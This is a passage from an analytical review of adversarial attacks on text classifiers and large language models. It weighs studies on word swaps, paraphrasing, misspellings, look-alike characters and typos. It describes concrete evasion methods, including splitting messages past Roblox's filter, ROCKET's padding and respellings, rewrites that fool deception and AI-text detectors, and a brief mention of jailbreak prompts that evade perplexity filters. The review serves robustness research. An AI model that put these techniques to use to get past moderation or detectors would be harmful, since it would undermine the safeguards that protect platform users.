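One of the reviews recommends a film to anyone who has trouble sleeping and calls it one of the "dullest" the writer has seen. TextFooler only replaced "dullest" with "neatest". That sentence now sounds like praise, but the rest of the review makes the opinion obvious, and raters gave the review the most negative sentiment score possible and 4.0 for naturalness. The crowd worker changed seven words, including "boggles" to "amazes", and that version scored 4.3 for naturalness. The genetic attack changed "pop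 in this movie" to "dad in this movie". Its version scored 1.5 for naturalness and didn't fool the classifier.

People needed far fewer queries than any program, averaging 10.9, though that figure leaves out the queries used to produce the coloured highlights. They also chose more common words. Mozes and colleagues analysed the valid successes in 2022 and found that the word a person replaced was typically about 1.6 times as common in the classifier's training data as the new word, compared with about 12 times for TextFooler. Rare words, which Hauser and colleagues blamed for the success of many attacks, therefore explain the human examples less well.

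### Writing new text

A language model can also write a text from scratch, so no original sentence limits the wording. Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022), in *NaturalAdversaries*, used GPT-2 this way to test classifiers for hate speech and for sentence pairs. They counted a text as natural if readers found it coherent, well formed and probably written by a person.

The method first finds the words that most influence a classifier's answer. One version, NA-LIME, estimates their influence from the classifier's outputs alone, while the other, NA-IG, uses the classifier's internal gradients. GPT-2 then learns to write a text from its label and influential words.

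To produce an adversarial example, the researchers give GPT-2 the influential words with the opposite label. Suppose the original pair is "It was sunny outside" and "It was too dark to see anything outside", which contradict each other. GPT-2 receives the words that made the classifier answer "contradiction" and is told to write a pair in which the second sentence follows from the first. If it succeeds, the new pair contains words that the classifier associates with the wrong answer.

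GPT-2 may write text that doesn't match the label it was given, so three crowd workers judged each text to establish the correct label. The study compared 150 texts from each version with the same number from TextFooler and from HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose which words to swap. It also tested all the texts on a second classifier that none of the attacks had targeted.

| Attack | Hate speech: natural | Fooled the target | Fooled the second classifier | Sentence pairs: natural | Fooled the target | Fooled the second classifier |
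|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 53% | 69% | 59% | 57% | 57% | 46% |
| HotFlip | 27% | 30% | 55% | 64% | 33% | 38% |
| NA-LIME | 67% | 30% | 55% | 73% | 31% | 43% |
| NA-IG | 73% | 21% | 36% | 89% | 27% | 42% |

GPT-2's texts were more natural than the altered ones, but in most cases they fooled the target less than half as often as TextFooler's. Some were both natural and effective. Of NA-IG's sentence pairs, 89 percent were natural and 27 percent were effective, so at least 16 percent were both, if the naturalness figures are shares of texts.

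It is harder to say how much the method adds to a classifier's ordinary mistakes. The study used two collections that people had written to be difficult for classifiers, and it doesn't report how often the classifiers erred on the original texts. The rule for hate speech may also have inflated the error rates. A text counted as toxic if just one of three workers thought so, which means some apparent failures could be cases where people disagreed.

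Natural examples were slightly more useful for training the hate-speech classifier. After Gabriel and colleagues trained it on 150 of NA-IG's texts, its score on a separate test rose from 55.0 to 56.7, compared with 55.6 after training on TextFooler's. For sentence pairs, training on any attack's texts made little difference.

### Rewording whole passages

Rewording falls between swapping words and writing a new text, because it can change phrases and sentence structure while keeping the content. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) compares an attack that rephrases text with a language model to the best word-swapping attack for each of several misinformation classifiers. Two linguists judged 350 cases in which both attacks succeeded, without knowing which attack produced which version.

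| Type of text | Rephrasing preferred for meaning | Rephrasing preferred for naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 64% | 53% |
| Claims for fact-checking | 66% | 40% |
| Rumours | 69% | 52% |
| Highly partisan news | 75% | 59% |

These percentages leave out cases where the linguists had no preference. Rephrasing had a clear advantage for meaning, but naturalness was close to a tie overall, and the linguists agreed with each other about naturalness only 63 percent of the time. The language model sometimes repeated itself, as in "belief beliefs". Because the linguists chose between two altered texts, their preferences don't show how many of the rephrasings were good.

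Other classifiers are meant to distinguish true stories from invented ones. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) found that GPT-4-turbo's rewrites of invented stories reduced a classifier's accuracy to 51 percent, about chance, when the rewrites targeted that classifier. Accuracy was between 63 and 78 percent when they did not.

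In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) gave people and Llama 3.3 the same task. The stories came from a collection in which some writers described real events from their lives and others invented a story to fit a short summary of such an event. The target classifier, ModernBERT, is a more recent relative of BERT and classified 78 percent of the stories correctly. The study used only those that ModernBERT had classified correctly with at least 80 percent confidence.

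Each attacker rewrote one story up to ten times and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each attempt. The instructions required the rewrites to be natural, grammatical and about as long as the original, and to keep the main facts and events recognisable.

To check validity, 349 other people rated from 1 to 5 how realistically the stories followed from summaries of the originals. The originals averaged 3.56, Llama's rewrites 3.66 and the human rewrites 3.15. The researchers kept all of Llama's rewrites but dropped the 70 lowest-rated human ones. The remaining human rewrites no longer differed strongly from the originals. In a 2021 study of movie reviews rewritten to fool a classifier, people's successful rewrites also kept the original sentiment less often than programs' did, although Pfründer and colleagues say that study found human changes stayed valid more often.

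| Goal | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make an invented story look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true story look invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |

Llama was better than people at getting the classifier to label a statement as true, but it rarely succeeded at the reverse. Its rewrites moved towards what the classifier labelled as true whichever goal it had, whereas people changed their approach to suit the goal. People's overall success rate would have been 40 percent rather than 52 percent if the study had counted the dropped rewrites as failures.

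Llama sometimes fooled the classifier even without instructions to do so. When the researchers only asked it to paraphrase the invented stories, a single rewrite led the classifier to label 35.4 percent of them true, compared with 53.8 percent on the first attempt with adversarial instructions. Some drop in confidence is likely whenever a study starts with cases the classifier labeled with high confidence, but 35.4 percent is still a high error rate for ordinary paraphrases. It suggests that the classifier could fail on stories that someone has only translated or tidied up.

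The validity check was limited because a summary of about three sentences can't show whether a rewrite changed smaller details, and all of Llama's rewrites were kept based on their average rating. The raters also didn't judge whether a text looked machine-written. Two simple classifiers that used 30 measures of language told Llama's rewrites from the originals 99 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 70 to 77 percent for the human rewrites. A recognisable style isn't necessarily unnatural, but a detector could use it to identify the rewrites.

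Rewriting can also fool classifiers that detect AI-written text. For *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues had six recent language models rewrite 16,000 human texts, using 36 methods meant to make the results harder to detect. In an audit of 2,000 rewrites, 42.3 to 78.2 percent fooled at least one detector, depending on the method. Three people examined 300 pairs of texts and judged at least 92 percent of the rewrites fluent and faithful to the original topic.

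Every method succeeded at least 42.3 percent of the time, and at most about 8 percent of the rewrites were poor, so roughly a third or more must have fooled a detector while staying fluent and on topic. However, the standard for success was lenient, because a rewrite only had to fool one detector.

### What each study holds fixed

These success rates measure different things, because the studies disagree about what a new text must preserve and how to establish the correct answer.

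| Study | What the new text had to keep | What settles the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues | Meaning and grammar, with single-word swaps only | The sentiment that readers see |
| Gabriel and colleagues | No original meaning | Readers' judgement of the new text |
| Przybyła and colleagues | Meaning | The label of the original text |
| Pfründer and colleagues | Main facts and events | Whether the events happened |
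| Li, Wang and colleagues | Topic | Whether a person or a language model wrote it |

Rewording an invented story doesn't make it true, as long as it still describes the same events. This avoids much of the validity problem in sentiment research, where a careless change can reverse a movie review's sentiment and make its label wrong. However, people can barely tell true stories from invented ones, whereas they can usually see that a review is negative. A classifier may therefore misjudge a reworded invented story because the text contains too little evidence for anyone to get it right.

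Whether a text counts as AI-written can be debatable. Li, Wang and colleagues used some methods that only lightly polish a person's text or that mix human and machine sentences. They count a detector as wrong if it labels such a text human, but not everyone would agree.

Despite these differences, the studies show that classifiers fail on some natural sentences and that word-swapping misses some of these failures. The clearest case is the 35.4 percent of invented stories that passed as true after a plain paraphrase, since no search was choosing words to fool the classifier. A strict word-swapping attack tests only the sentences it can reach from one original by replacing single words, so a low success rate doesn't set an upper limit on how often a classifier fails on natural text.

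It is still unclear how many more failures people would find by rewriting movie reviews freely. In another practice task, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues let the crowd workers write adversarial reviews from scratch, and 80 percent of the reviews fooled RoBERTa. The study doesn't report how often independent readers agreed with the intended sentiment, so some of RoBERTa's apparent mistakes may have been correct answers.

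## When does an attacker need text that looks natural?

Many of the studies described so far count an attack as a failure if readers can tell that a program altered the text. This criterion makes sense only if somebody reads the text and would react differently if they noticed something odd. A person who posts insults may not care how strange they look, as long as they get past the filter and the target understands them.

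### What attackers want and what they can do

Gilmer and colleagues argue that before calling an attack a security threat, researchers should state what the attacker wants, knows about the model, and can submit as input. They wrote mainly about images, but the five kinds of input they describe apply to text too.

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
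| A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match, altered to get past a copyright detector |
| Any input that looks real to a person | A disguise that fools both a face-recognition camera and the guards |
| Any input with the required content | A spam email that delivers an advertisement |
| Any input at all | Anything that unlocks a stolen phone through its face recognition |

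Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a real system whose attackers would need undetectable changes, although much of the research on adversarial images assumes them. Subtle changes can help, for instance by letting an attack go on longer before anyone notices, but attackers who can't manage them can usually make cruder ones or start from a different input.

The people who see the altered input may even want the attack to succeed. Viewers of a pirated boxing match will tolerate odd cropping because they want to watch the fight, while guards looking for intruders will be less tolerant of an odd mask.

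Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether an attacker would use an adversarial example at all. Researchers have altered stop signs so that a car's software misreads them, but an attacker could more easily knock a sign over.

### The case for crude attacks

*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar argument about text. Someone who wants to post abuse has to get it past the filter and still have readers understand it. Neither aim requires a small change or good grammar. Yet most attacks limit the size of the change, and their inventors test them on movie reviews and sentence pairs, where nobody has much reason to attack. Chen and colleagues accept that synonym attacks can be useful for purposes such as producing training data, but not as evidence of a security problem.

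They put three goals first: fooling the detector, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries. Small changes and fluent wording come second. They also assume that the attacker sees only the detector's decision, not its confidence.

Advbench is a collection of ten datasets for testing attacks under these conditions, with two each for misinformation, fake reviews, toxic comments, spam and sensitive information. ROCKET, a deliberately simple attack built alongside Advbench, adds harmless words to the start or end of a text, then inserts spaces or characters and deletes, swaps or replaces letters until the model's decision changes. For example, it might change "foolish" to "foo lish" or "foo1ish".

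ROCKET's success rate against BERT ranged from about 1 percent on one spam dataset to 97 percent on computer-generated product reviews. No attack succeeded more than 6.5 percent of the time on either of the two spam datasets. On hateful tweets, ROCKET succeeded 72 percent of the time with about 19 queries, while TextFooler succeeded 10 percent of the time with 78. This comparison puts TextFooler at a disadvantage because it normally relies on confidence scores.

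Three annotators then judged whether the harmful meaning had survived, on a scale from 0 to 2. For toxic comments, ROCKET averaged 1.98, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-Attack 0.35. In one rude comment, PWWS replaced "toaster" with "wassailer".

ROCKET's result on toxic comments is less impressive than it looks. According to the settings in the appendix, the attack added the word "peace" 180 times to the end of each comment. The hateful tweets averaged 14 words, so a site could stop most of these attacks with a rule against repetition. The additions also lowered the texts' perplexity, which made them look more fluent. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because language models have seen a lot of informal writing, but a simpler explanation is that another "peace" is easy to predict after the first few dozen.

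### When a reader has to be convinced

Dyrmishi and colleagues see no threat in text that its readers find unnatural. In their example, a detector missed an altered fake-news story, but few readers would have believed it because the changes had introduced names such as "Donald Hobo". Tonni and colleagues answer Chen's argument by noting that shoppers will dismiss fake reviews that look computer-generated, and that people who receive phishing emails have often learned to look for errors.

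Chen and colleagues had already conceded that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent. The two sides therefore disagree more about which attackers to study than about the facts.

Researchers disagree about misspellings. Dyrmishi and colleagues left character-level attacks out of their survey because people notice them easily and a spelling checker can reverse them. An earlier review, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), likewise describes text with invalid words as impractical for attacking a real system and acceptable only for making models more robust.

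But readers may notice a typo without suspecting that a program altered the text. Tonni and colleagues show two alterations of a review that began "graced with the kind of social texture and realism". One changed "graced" to "gaced", which looks like an ordinary typing mistake. The other, produced by TextFooler, began "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike", which is correctly spelled but much stranger.

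### Misspellings and look-alike characters in real messages

People do alter their spelling to get past filters. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, 2026) draws on about two million chat messages from four games on Roblox, a platform popular with children. Roblox replaces filtered words with hash marks, so users can see at once which parts of a message were blocked. One user tried to name the chat service Discord, saw that the name was blocked, and tried an abbreviation. The user then described it as "the app that starts with disco", followed by "ends with" and "rd" in separate messages.

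Kaushik and Hasan examined 12,612 messages from 94 users whom the filter had repeatedly blocked. These users replaced letters with symbols, changed spellings and used code words, but most often they split a message over several lines. The word-swapping attacks in earlier studies can't split a message this way because they alter one text at a time. The study describes how persistent users evade the filter, but it doesn't estimate how common each method is.

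Researchers' simulated misspellings often differ from the ones people use. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) used several attacks to alter the spelling of more than 3,000 offensive words, then searched 34 million comments on news sites for the results. Only 7.1 percent of the spellings from TextBugger, an attack meant to imitate typos, appeared in the comments, as did 0.13 percent of those from VIPER, which uses accented and look-alike characters. The researchers' own attack, ANTHRO, takes its spellings from other collections of online writing, and 55.7 percent of them appeared in the comments.

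These percentages measure how many of the spellings people use at all, not the share of abusive comments that contain one. TextBugger did better in a second test with five common offensive words, where 51.6 percent of its spellings had each been written by at least 50 Reddit users.

The data on scam emails are better. For *BitAbuse*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected messages that people had reported between 2017 and 2022 to a website about Bitcoin fraud. About 8 percent of the English sentences (26,591 of 325,580) contained look-alike characters, such as accented vowels or Greek letters in place of English ones. In these sentences, the scammers had altered 58 percent of the words on average. A recipient could hardly miss the changes in "promísè tó dëáctivàte", but could still read it.

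The 8 percent is a share of sentences in one kind of scam, not of spam in general. It may also count a sentence many times if scammers sent the same text to many people. People can report only the messages they see, so the figure leaves out any that a filter blocked.

Defenders seem mostly able to undo look-alike character changes. Lee and colleagues trained a small network to restore the original words, and it got 99.8 percent of them right in the real scam sentences and 95.3 percent in sentences altered by VIPER. With only 1 percent of the data for training, the figures were 97.0 and 53.2 percent, so the real scammers' changes were much more predictable than the simulated ones. Near-copies of some test sentences may have been in the training data, which would inflate the results on real scams.

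The claim that spelling changes are reversible holds much better for look-alike characters than for the respellings people actually use. Le and colleagues corrected accents, look-alike characters and spelling before passing text to BERT and RoBERTa. VIPER, which substitutes look-alike characters, then succeeded at most 18 percent of the time, but ANTHRO, which uses human respellings, still succeeded 74 percent of the time on average. Spelling correctors are built for certain kinds of mistakes, while people can invent a new spelling just by repeating a letter.

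### What each use requires

The table covers four kinds of attacker and one purpose that involves no attacker at all.

| Use | Must the text keep its message? | Must it look natural? | Which objection still applies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse posted past a filter | Yes, the target must recognise the abuse | No | Loss of meaning |
| Phishing message | Yes, the reader must know what to do | Yes if it poses as a trusted sender, less so if it is a threat | Loss of meaning, and often odd wording |
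| Fake product review | Only the recommendation | Yes | Loss of the recommendation, and odd wording |
| Document that only a machine reads | Only content that it needs for its purpose | No | The machine's answer may be correct |
| Estimating errors on ordinary users' text | The correct answer must be known | Only as far as users' own writing does | The text may be too rare to matter |

Natural wording doesn't help much in posting abuse, even if a moderator reads the post, because the moderator will remove a readable insult whether or not the spelling is odd. Synonym attacks are still a poor way to post abuse because they tend to lose the insult. A low validity score is therefore a good objection to them here, but a high suspicion score isn't.

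A phishing message that claims to be from a bank has to read like something the bank would send, so both objections apply. But some blackmail messages in the BitAbuse collection threaten to send an embarrassing video to the recipient's contacts, and odd letters may not make that threat less frightening. We don't know how much clumsy wording reduces responses to either kind of message, because the large studies of readers' suspicion used movie and service reviews.

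The writer of a fake product review has to convince shoppers, but can choose almost any wording that recommends the product. ROCKET's 97 percent success rate on computer-generated reviews is weak evidence of this threat, because the attack added the word "up" eleven times to each review and misspelled other words. Annotators judged that such attacks usually kept the deceptive content, but nobody asked whether a shopper would trust the result. The critics are right to discount these examples, but they can't conclude that the detector is safe, because an attacker can write a new review or have a language model reword the old one.

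Chen and colleagues considered paraphrasing attacks unlikely because they require a paraphrasing model. That was reasonable in 2022, but an attacker who needs natural text can now get it much more easily by having a chatbot reword a message.

An attacker doesn't need natural-looking text if only a machine will read it. Suppose a program approves loans by itself, and an applicant finds that adding a paragraph of gibberish makes approval more likely. The applicant can use the gibberish however strange it looks, though an occasional human audit would make natural wording useful again. Some inputs also have to keep working after they fool the model. Malware, for example, still has to run once it gets past a detector.

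This is an adversarial example only if the program's answer is also wrong. If the applicant invents a higher income, the program may be right to approve the loan based on the figures it received. The applicant has then simply lied, which is probably easier than searching for gibberish that fools the program.

### Errors on ordinary users' text

A developer may want to know how often a classifier will fail when nobody is trying to fool it. For this purpose, the important question is how often people write the texts that cause errors:

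ordinary error rate = Σ P(x) · e(x),

where P(x) is the share of users' texts that read x, and e(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 if it doesn't. An attack's success rate takes no account of P(x).

Suppose there are 50 equally likely typos a user could make in a review, and one of them changes the classifier's answer. An attacker who tries all 50 will always succeed, but a user who makes one of these typos has a 2 percent chance of causing the error. If only one user in ten makes a typo, the chance for a random user is 0.2 percent.

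Le and colleagues tested Perspective, a widely used service for detecting toxic comments, on text with respelled words. When they replaced words at random with respellings that people had written, its precision fell from 0.95 to 0.90 with a quarter of the words changed, and to 0.82 with half changed. When an attack chose among ANTHRO's and TextBugger's spellings to fool the service, precision fell to 0.12. Even the random test is probably harsher than ordinary use, since few people respell a quarter of their words.

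People respell words for a reason. Le, Ye and colleagues (2023) note in *CRYPTEXT* that some respellings are meant to avoid a filter, as in "suic1de", while others add an opinion, as in "democRATs". When they searched Twitter for "democrats", 67 percent of the tweets they found were negative, compared with 87 percent when they included altered spellings. If a researcher puts "democRATs" into a neutral sentence, the spelling is realistic but the sentence may no longer be neutral, so a classifier that changes its answer could be right.

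A labelled sample of what users actually write avoids these problems. Without one, a developer needs to know how common each kind of alteration is and what sort of text it appears in. Wang and colleagues object that most adversarial sentences never occur in reality. Their objection is strongest for estimating the ordinary error rate, because sentences that nobody writes don't contribute to it. But their detector can't reliably identify those sentences, since it also rejects many ordinary misspellings.

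## Are attacks on today's large language models realistic?

Word swaps and misspellings can still make a large language model give a wrong answer, though usually less often than they fooled BERT. Few of the tests from 2025 and 2026 had people check whether the altered text still meant the same thing. Better evidence of realistic failures comes from ordinary typing mistakes, which lower the accuracy of even GPT-5.4, a 2026 model.

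### What changes when the model follows a prompt

A fine-tuned BERT receives a text and returns one of a few labels. A large language model receives a prompt, which often contains an instruction ("Is this review positive or negative?") and data (the review). An attacker may control only one of these. For example, someone who posts a review can change its wording but not the website's instruction. An ordinary user can mistype either part.

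Researchers differ in which part of the prompt they alter. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts typos only in the data, while *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) lets attacks change the instruction too. Changing the instruction adds another way for an example to be invalid, since the model may be following the new instruction correctly.

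Some tasks also have no fixed answer. When a model grades an essay, for example, there is no label for an attack to change, so researchers have to decide how much the grade must differ to count as an error.

Finally, a large language model may recover the intended word from a misspelling. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When they reduced the model's attention to unusual word fragments, its accuracy on maths problems fell by up to 31 points. They conclude that the model was using the fragments to reconstruct the intended text.

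### How people filtered Adversarial GLUE

The best-known attempt to build a test from valid adversarial examples predates today's chat models. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) attacked texts from five tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They used eight automatic attacks, including TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, which they chose because it adds typos.

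A program first filtered the results, keeping only examples that fooled all three models used to build the test (BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of several RoBERTa models). It also dropped word-level examples with more than 15 percent of their words changed. Five trained crowd workers then labelled each remaining example, and the researchers kept it if at least four workers agreed on the original label.

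The table shows the attacks' success rates before and after all the filtering. QQP is the task of deciding whether two questions are duplicates, and RTE and QNLI are sentence-pair tasks.

| Task | Average of eight attacks | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 63.5% → 6.5% | 95.4% → 9.0% | 88.1% → 8.9% |
| MNLI | 65.5% → 3.8% | 61.5% → 1.6% | 69.4% → 8.9% |
| RTE | 71.4% → 6.9% | 75.7% → 8.1% | 85.9% → 10.0% |
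| QNLI | 64.3% → 3.9% | 67.0% → 2.9% | 82.5% → 5.9% |
| QQP | 42.3% → 2.0% | 48.6% → 1.7% | 57.9% → 5.9% |

Wang, Xu and colleagues overstate what the crowd workers found when they write that around 90 percent of the examples change the meaning or mislead people. The program had already removed 60 to 80 percent of the examples, many because they didn't fool all three models, which has nothing to do with validity. Of the examples the workers saw, 30 to 40 percent failed because the workers disagreed, and another 20 to 30 percent because the label had changed. The workers therefore accepted roughly 30 to 50 percent, which is still a poor result for examples that had already passed a limit on the number of changed words.

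TextBugger's typos survived more often than TextFooler's synonyms on all five tasks, though the difference was small on SST-2 and RTE. This fits the earlier evidence that a misspelling is more likely than a bad synonym to preserve the meaning. But the workers judged only the label, so the final test includes clumsy and misspelled sentences.

The AdvGLUE researchers added about 1,760 of the 4,978 test examples without their round of annotator checks, although their website describes every example as one on which annotators strongly agreed. Some of these came from earlier datasets that people had written or built from templates. Others had a random web address added, or the words "and true is true" repeated five times. Such additions probably don't change the answer, but few people would write them.

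Every model did much worse on the new test than on GLUE. The large version of BERT fell from an average score of 85.8 to 33.7, and DeBERTa, a later model and the best of those tested, fell from 92.7 to 60.9. These scores don't measure how often a model fails on altered text, because the researchers kept only those automatically generated examples that fooled BERT and RoBERTa. A later model can do better just because its weaknesses differ from those of these two models.

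DeBERTa's results also varied with the kind of example. It answered 75 percent of the typo examples correctly, but only 23 percent of the naturally worded ones from ANLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people had written to fool earlier models.

Researchers still use tests of this kind on larger models. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, uses a successor called AdvGLUE++ to measure how much accuracy drops on texts altered by attacks such as TextBugger, TextFooler and SememePSO, another word-swapping attack. In 2021, the combined filters removed at least 87 percent of the examples from each of these three attacks on every task. A drop in accuracy on such texts is therefore hard to interpret unless somebody has rechecked the labels.

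### Word swaps in exam questions

Dubrovsky and colleagues tested whether an attack could make one language model look worse than others on a public test. They used BAE's word replacements and DeepWordBug's misspellings to alter 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The attacks had access to the probability that the model gave to each answer. The table shows each model's accuracy when it was the target.

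| Target model | Original questions | After BAE | After DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 74% | 52% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 53% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 59% | 47% | 47% |

These results correspond to attack success rates of about 20 to 30 percent for BAE and 12 to 20 percent for DeepWordBug. Both attacks have often exceeded 70 percent against BERT on short movie reviews. The tasks and checks differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that larger models are more robust. These three models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026.

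The questions passed only automatic checks, and Dubrovsky and colleagues acknowledge that word replacements can subtly change the meaning. Some successful edits put unusual words such as "altitude" into technical questions, and another changed "Answer:" to "note". Any reply other than a single letter counted as wrong, so a model able to answer the question could have failed because the prompt no longer clearly asked for an answer.

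In a second version of the attack, an edit counted only if the target model got the question wrong and the other two models still got it right. The researchers added this rule to make the attack selective, but it is also a rough check on validity, because an answer that two other models still choose is probably still correct. With this rule, BAE lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 59 to 46 percent, while Qwen2-7B's stayed at 74 percent and Llama-3.1-8B's rose slightly. Most of Mistral's new errors are therefore probably real mistakes. Several of the other selective results cover only college chemistry, so they can't be compared with accuracy on the full set.

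Another experiment supports this reading of the rule. Dubrovsky and colleagues trained a language model to paraphrase the questions, and its paraphrases lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by up to 10 points. When they relaxed the requirement that the other models' answers stay the same, the paraphrases often lost the questions' original meaning.

The researchers also suggest that larger models may be especially sensitive to such attacks. In one test, BAE lowered the accuracy of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model by 17 points and that of a 1-billion-parameter version by only 3. But all the altered questions were designed to fool the larger model. A fair comparison would require attacking each model separately.

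Word-level attacks do much worse when the attacker can't query the target model. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) tested systems that look up evidence for a claim and use a language model to decide whether it is true. TextFooler, CLARE and two misspelling attacks needed probabilities that these systems don't reveal, so the researchers prepared the examples on substitute models. At most 3.9 percent of the examples fooled the real systems.

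Rewriting the whole claim with a language model worked on 20 to 40 percent of claims, with at most ten attempts for each, and succeeded 15 to 36 percent of the time without learning from failed attempts. Automatic checks required each rewrite to keep the central claim and read coherently. Those checks may have been too lenient, because the defence that Bethany and colleagues built afterwards targets complicated sentences and hedging. Adding a hedge to a false claim can make it less false, and language models used as judges often missed such changes in strength in the experiments.

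Some attackers use prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Early automatically optimised prompts of this kind contained gibberish, which a filter could flag by its high perplexity. Later ones were fluent enough to make such a filter much less useful.

### Can small edits raise a research paper's grade?

Authors have a motive to fool a model that reviews their research papers. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Reviewer*, asked four language models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, to score papers from 1 to 10 on eight aspects, such as originality and clarity. They then looked for the passages that the model's review had drawn on and altered them with five attacks. These were DeepWordBug, TextFooler, BERT-Attack, PuncAttack (which inserts punctuation into words) and StyleAdv (which rewrites sentences in the style of the Bible).

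The attacks succeeded 71 to 92 percent of the time on 523 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. But an attack counted as successful if it raised the sum of the eight scores by even one point, out of a possible 80. The average rise was between 2.4 and 4.7 points, or about 0.3 to 0.6 points per score. That could matter for a paper near the acceptance threshold, but it wouldn't give a bad paper the scores of a good one.

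Some of the rise may be due to chance. The models' answers were partly random, and the attacks made an average of 25 to 69 queries per paper while looking for the highest score. Scoring an unchanged paper that many times would probably also produce a higher score now and then. To measure the effect of the attacks themselves, one would need to compare their scores with the best score from the same number of queries on the unchanged paper.

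These results can't be checked against a correct grade, but an edit should at least leave the paper's content unchanged. Lin and colleagues show five versions of a sentence about a model that helps with "implicit relation discovery". TextFooler changed "model" to "paragon", which is odd but leaves the technical claim recognisable. BERT-Attack's version reads well, but it makes a different scientific claim because "implicit" became "explicit".

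To find out whether readers would notice the changes, Lin and colleagues recruited 31 master's and doctoral students who knew the field. The students saw a clean paper and an altered one, and had to pick the altered one or say they couldn't tell. In a second task, they learned that a paper had been attacked and tried to find the altered paragraph.

The published accuracy figures seem to exclude everyone who couldn't tell, since accuracy and uncertainty sometimes add up to more than 100 percent. All the figures are consistent with 29 answers per attack, so the table uses that number to estimate how many of all the answers were correct.

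| Attack | Couldn't tell which paper | Accuracy of those who chose | Chose the altered paper, of all answers | Found the paragraph, of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 55% | 62% | 28% | 83% |
| PuncAttack | 41% | 88% | 52% | 62% |
| TextFooler | 45% | 63% | 34% | 24% |
| BERT-Attack | 72% | 50% | 14% | 7% |
| StyleAdv | 24% | 73% | 55% | 14% |

If the estimate is right, the 50 percent accuracy for BERT-Attack comes from just eight people. Only about half of the answers were correct even for PuncAttack, which produced words such as "c&onjunction". The high share of people who couldn't tell is better evidence that BERT-Attack's changes were hard to see.

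The earlier studies of suspicion used short reviews, and these results suggest that altered words are easier to miss in a long paper. An actual reviewer would be even less likely to notice them, with no clean copy to compare and no warning of an attack. But Lin and colleagues attribute BERT-Attack's stealth to synonyms that preserve the meaning, and the study didn't test this explanation. A reader can overlook "explicit" because it fits the sentence, even though it is the wrong word.

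### Typing mistakes without an attacker

Users make typos in prompts, and random typos are a fairer test of ordinary use than typos chosen to fool the model. Zhu and colleagues altered one word in ten by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapping two adjacent letters. The table shows average accuracy on four tests: questions about a passage, everyday physical reasoning, choosing how a text continues, and school maths problems.

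| Model | No typos | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Letting GPT-5.4 reason before answering didn't help, and its accuracy with typos was lower in that mode. But the GPT models answered only 100 questions per test, compared with 1,000 for the open models, so part of the difference between the two modes could be chance. Adding filler words such as "um" to the open models' prompts made almost no difference.

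Some of these errors are correct answers to a changed problem. The typos could fall on numbers, and if a swap turns 48 into 84, a model that solves the new maths problem correctly is marked wrong. In an analysis of four open models, swapped letters or digits turned a correct answer into a wrong one 77 percent of the time if they affected a number, and 33 percent of the time if they didn't. Zhu and colleagues interpret the first figure as showing that numbers are hard to recover from the rest of the text. That is true, but it also means that many of those examples are invalid. The 33 percent is better evidence of fragility, because people can usually still read a word with two letters swapped.

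Correcting the text first did not reliably help. With Llama-3.1-8B, a spelling checker recovered 30 percent of the accuracy lost to neighbouring-key typos on the passage questions, but it made results worse when letters were swapped. When the model corrected its own prompt, accuracy on passage questions with neighbouring-key typos fell from 73 to 13 percent because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on.

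Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem with numbers by leaving them unaltered, and they also tested whether their typos looked natural. Their program, MulTypo, uses the keyboard layout of each language, makes mistakes more often in long words, and swaps adjacent letters only when a typist would use different hands for them. At least 15 people per language judged sentences with these typos and sentences with random ones. In English, they found an average of 10.0 out of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of those with random typos. MulTypo did significantly better in all of the 12 languages except Arabic.

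Two thirds of the sentences had 40 or 70 typos per hundred words, far more than most people make. The readers therefore seem to have judged the kind of mistake more than the number, and the results don't show that text with this many typos is realistic.

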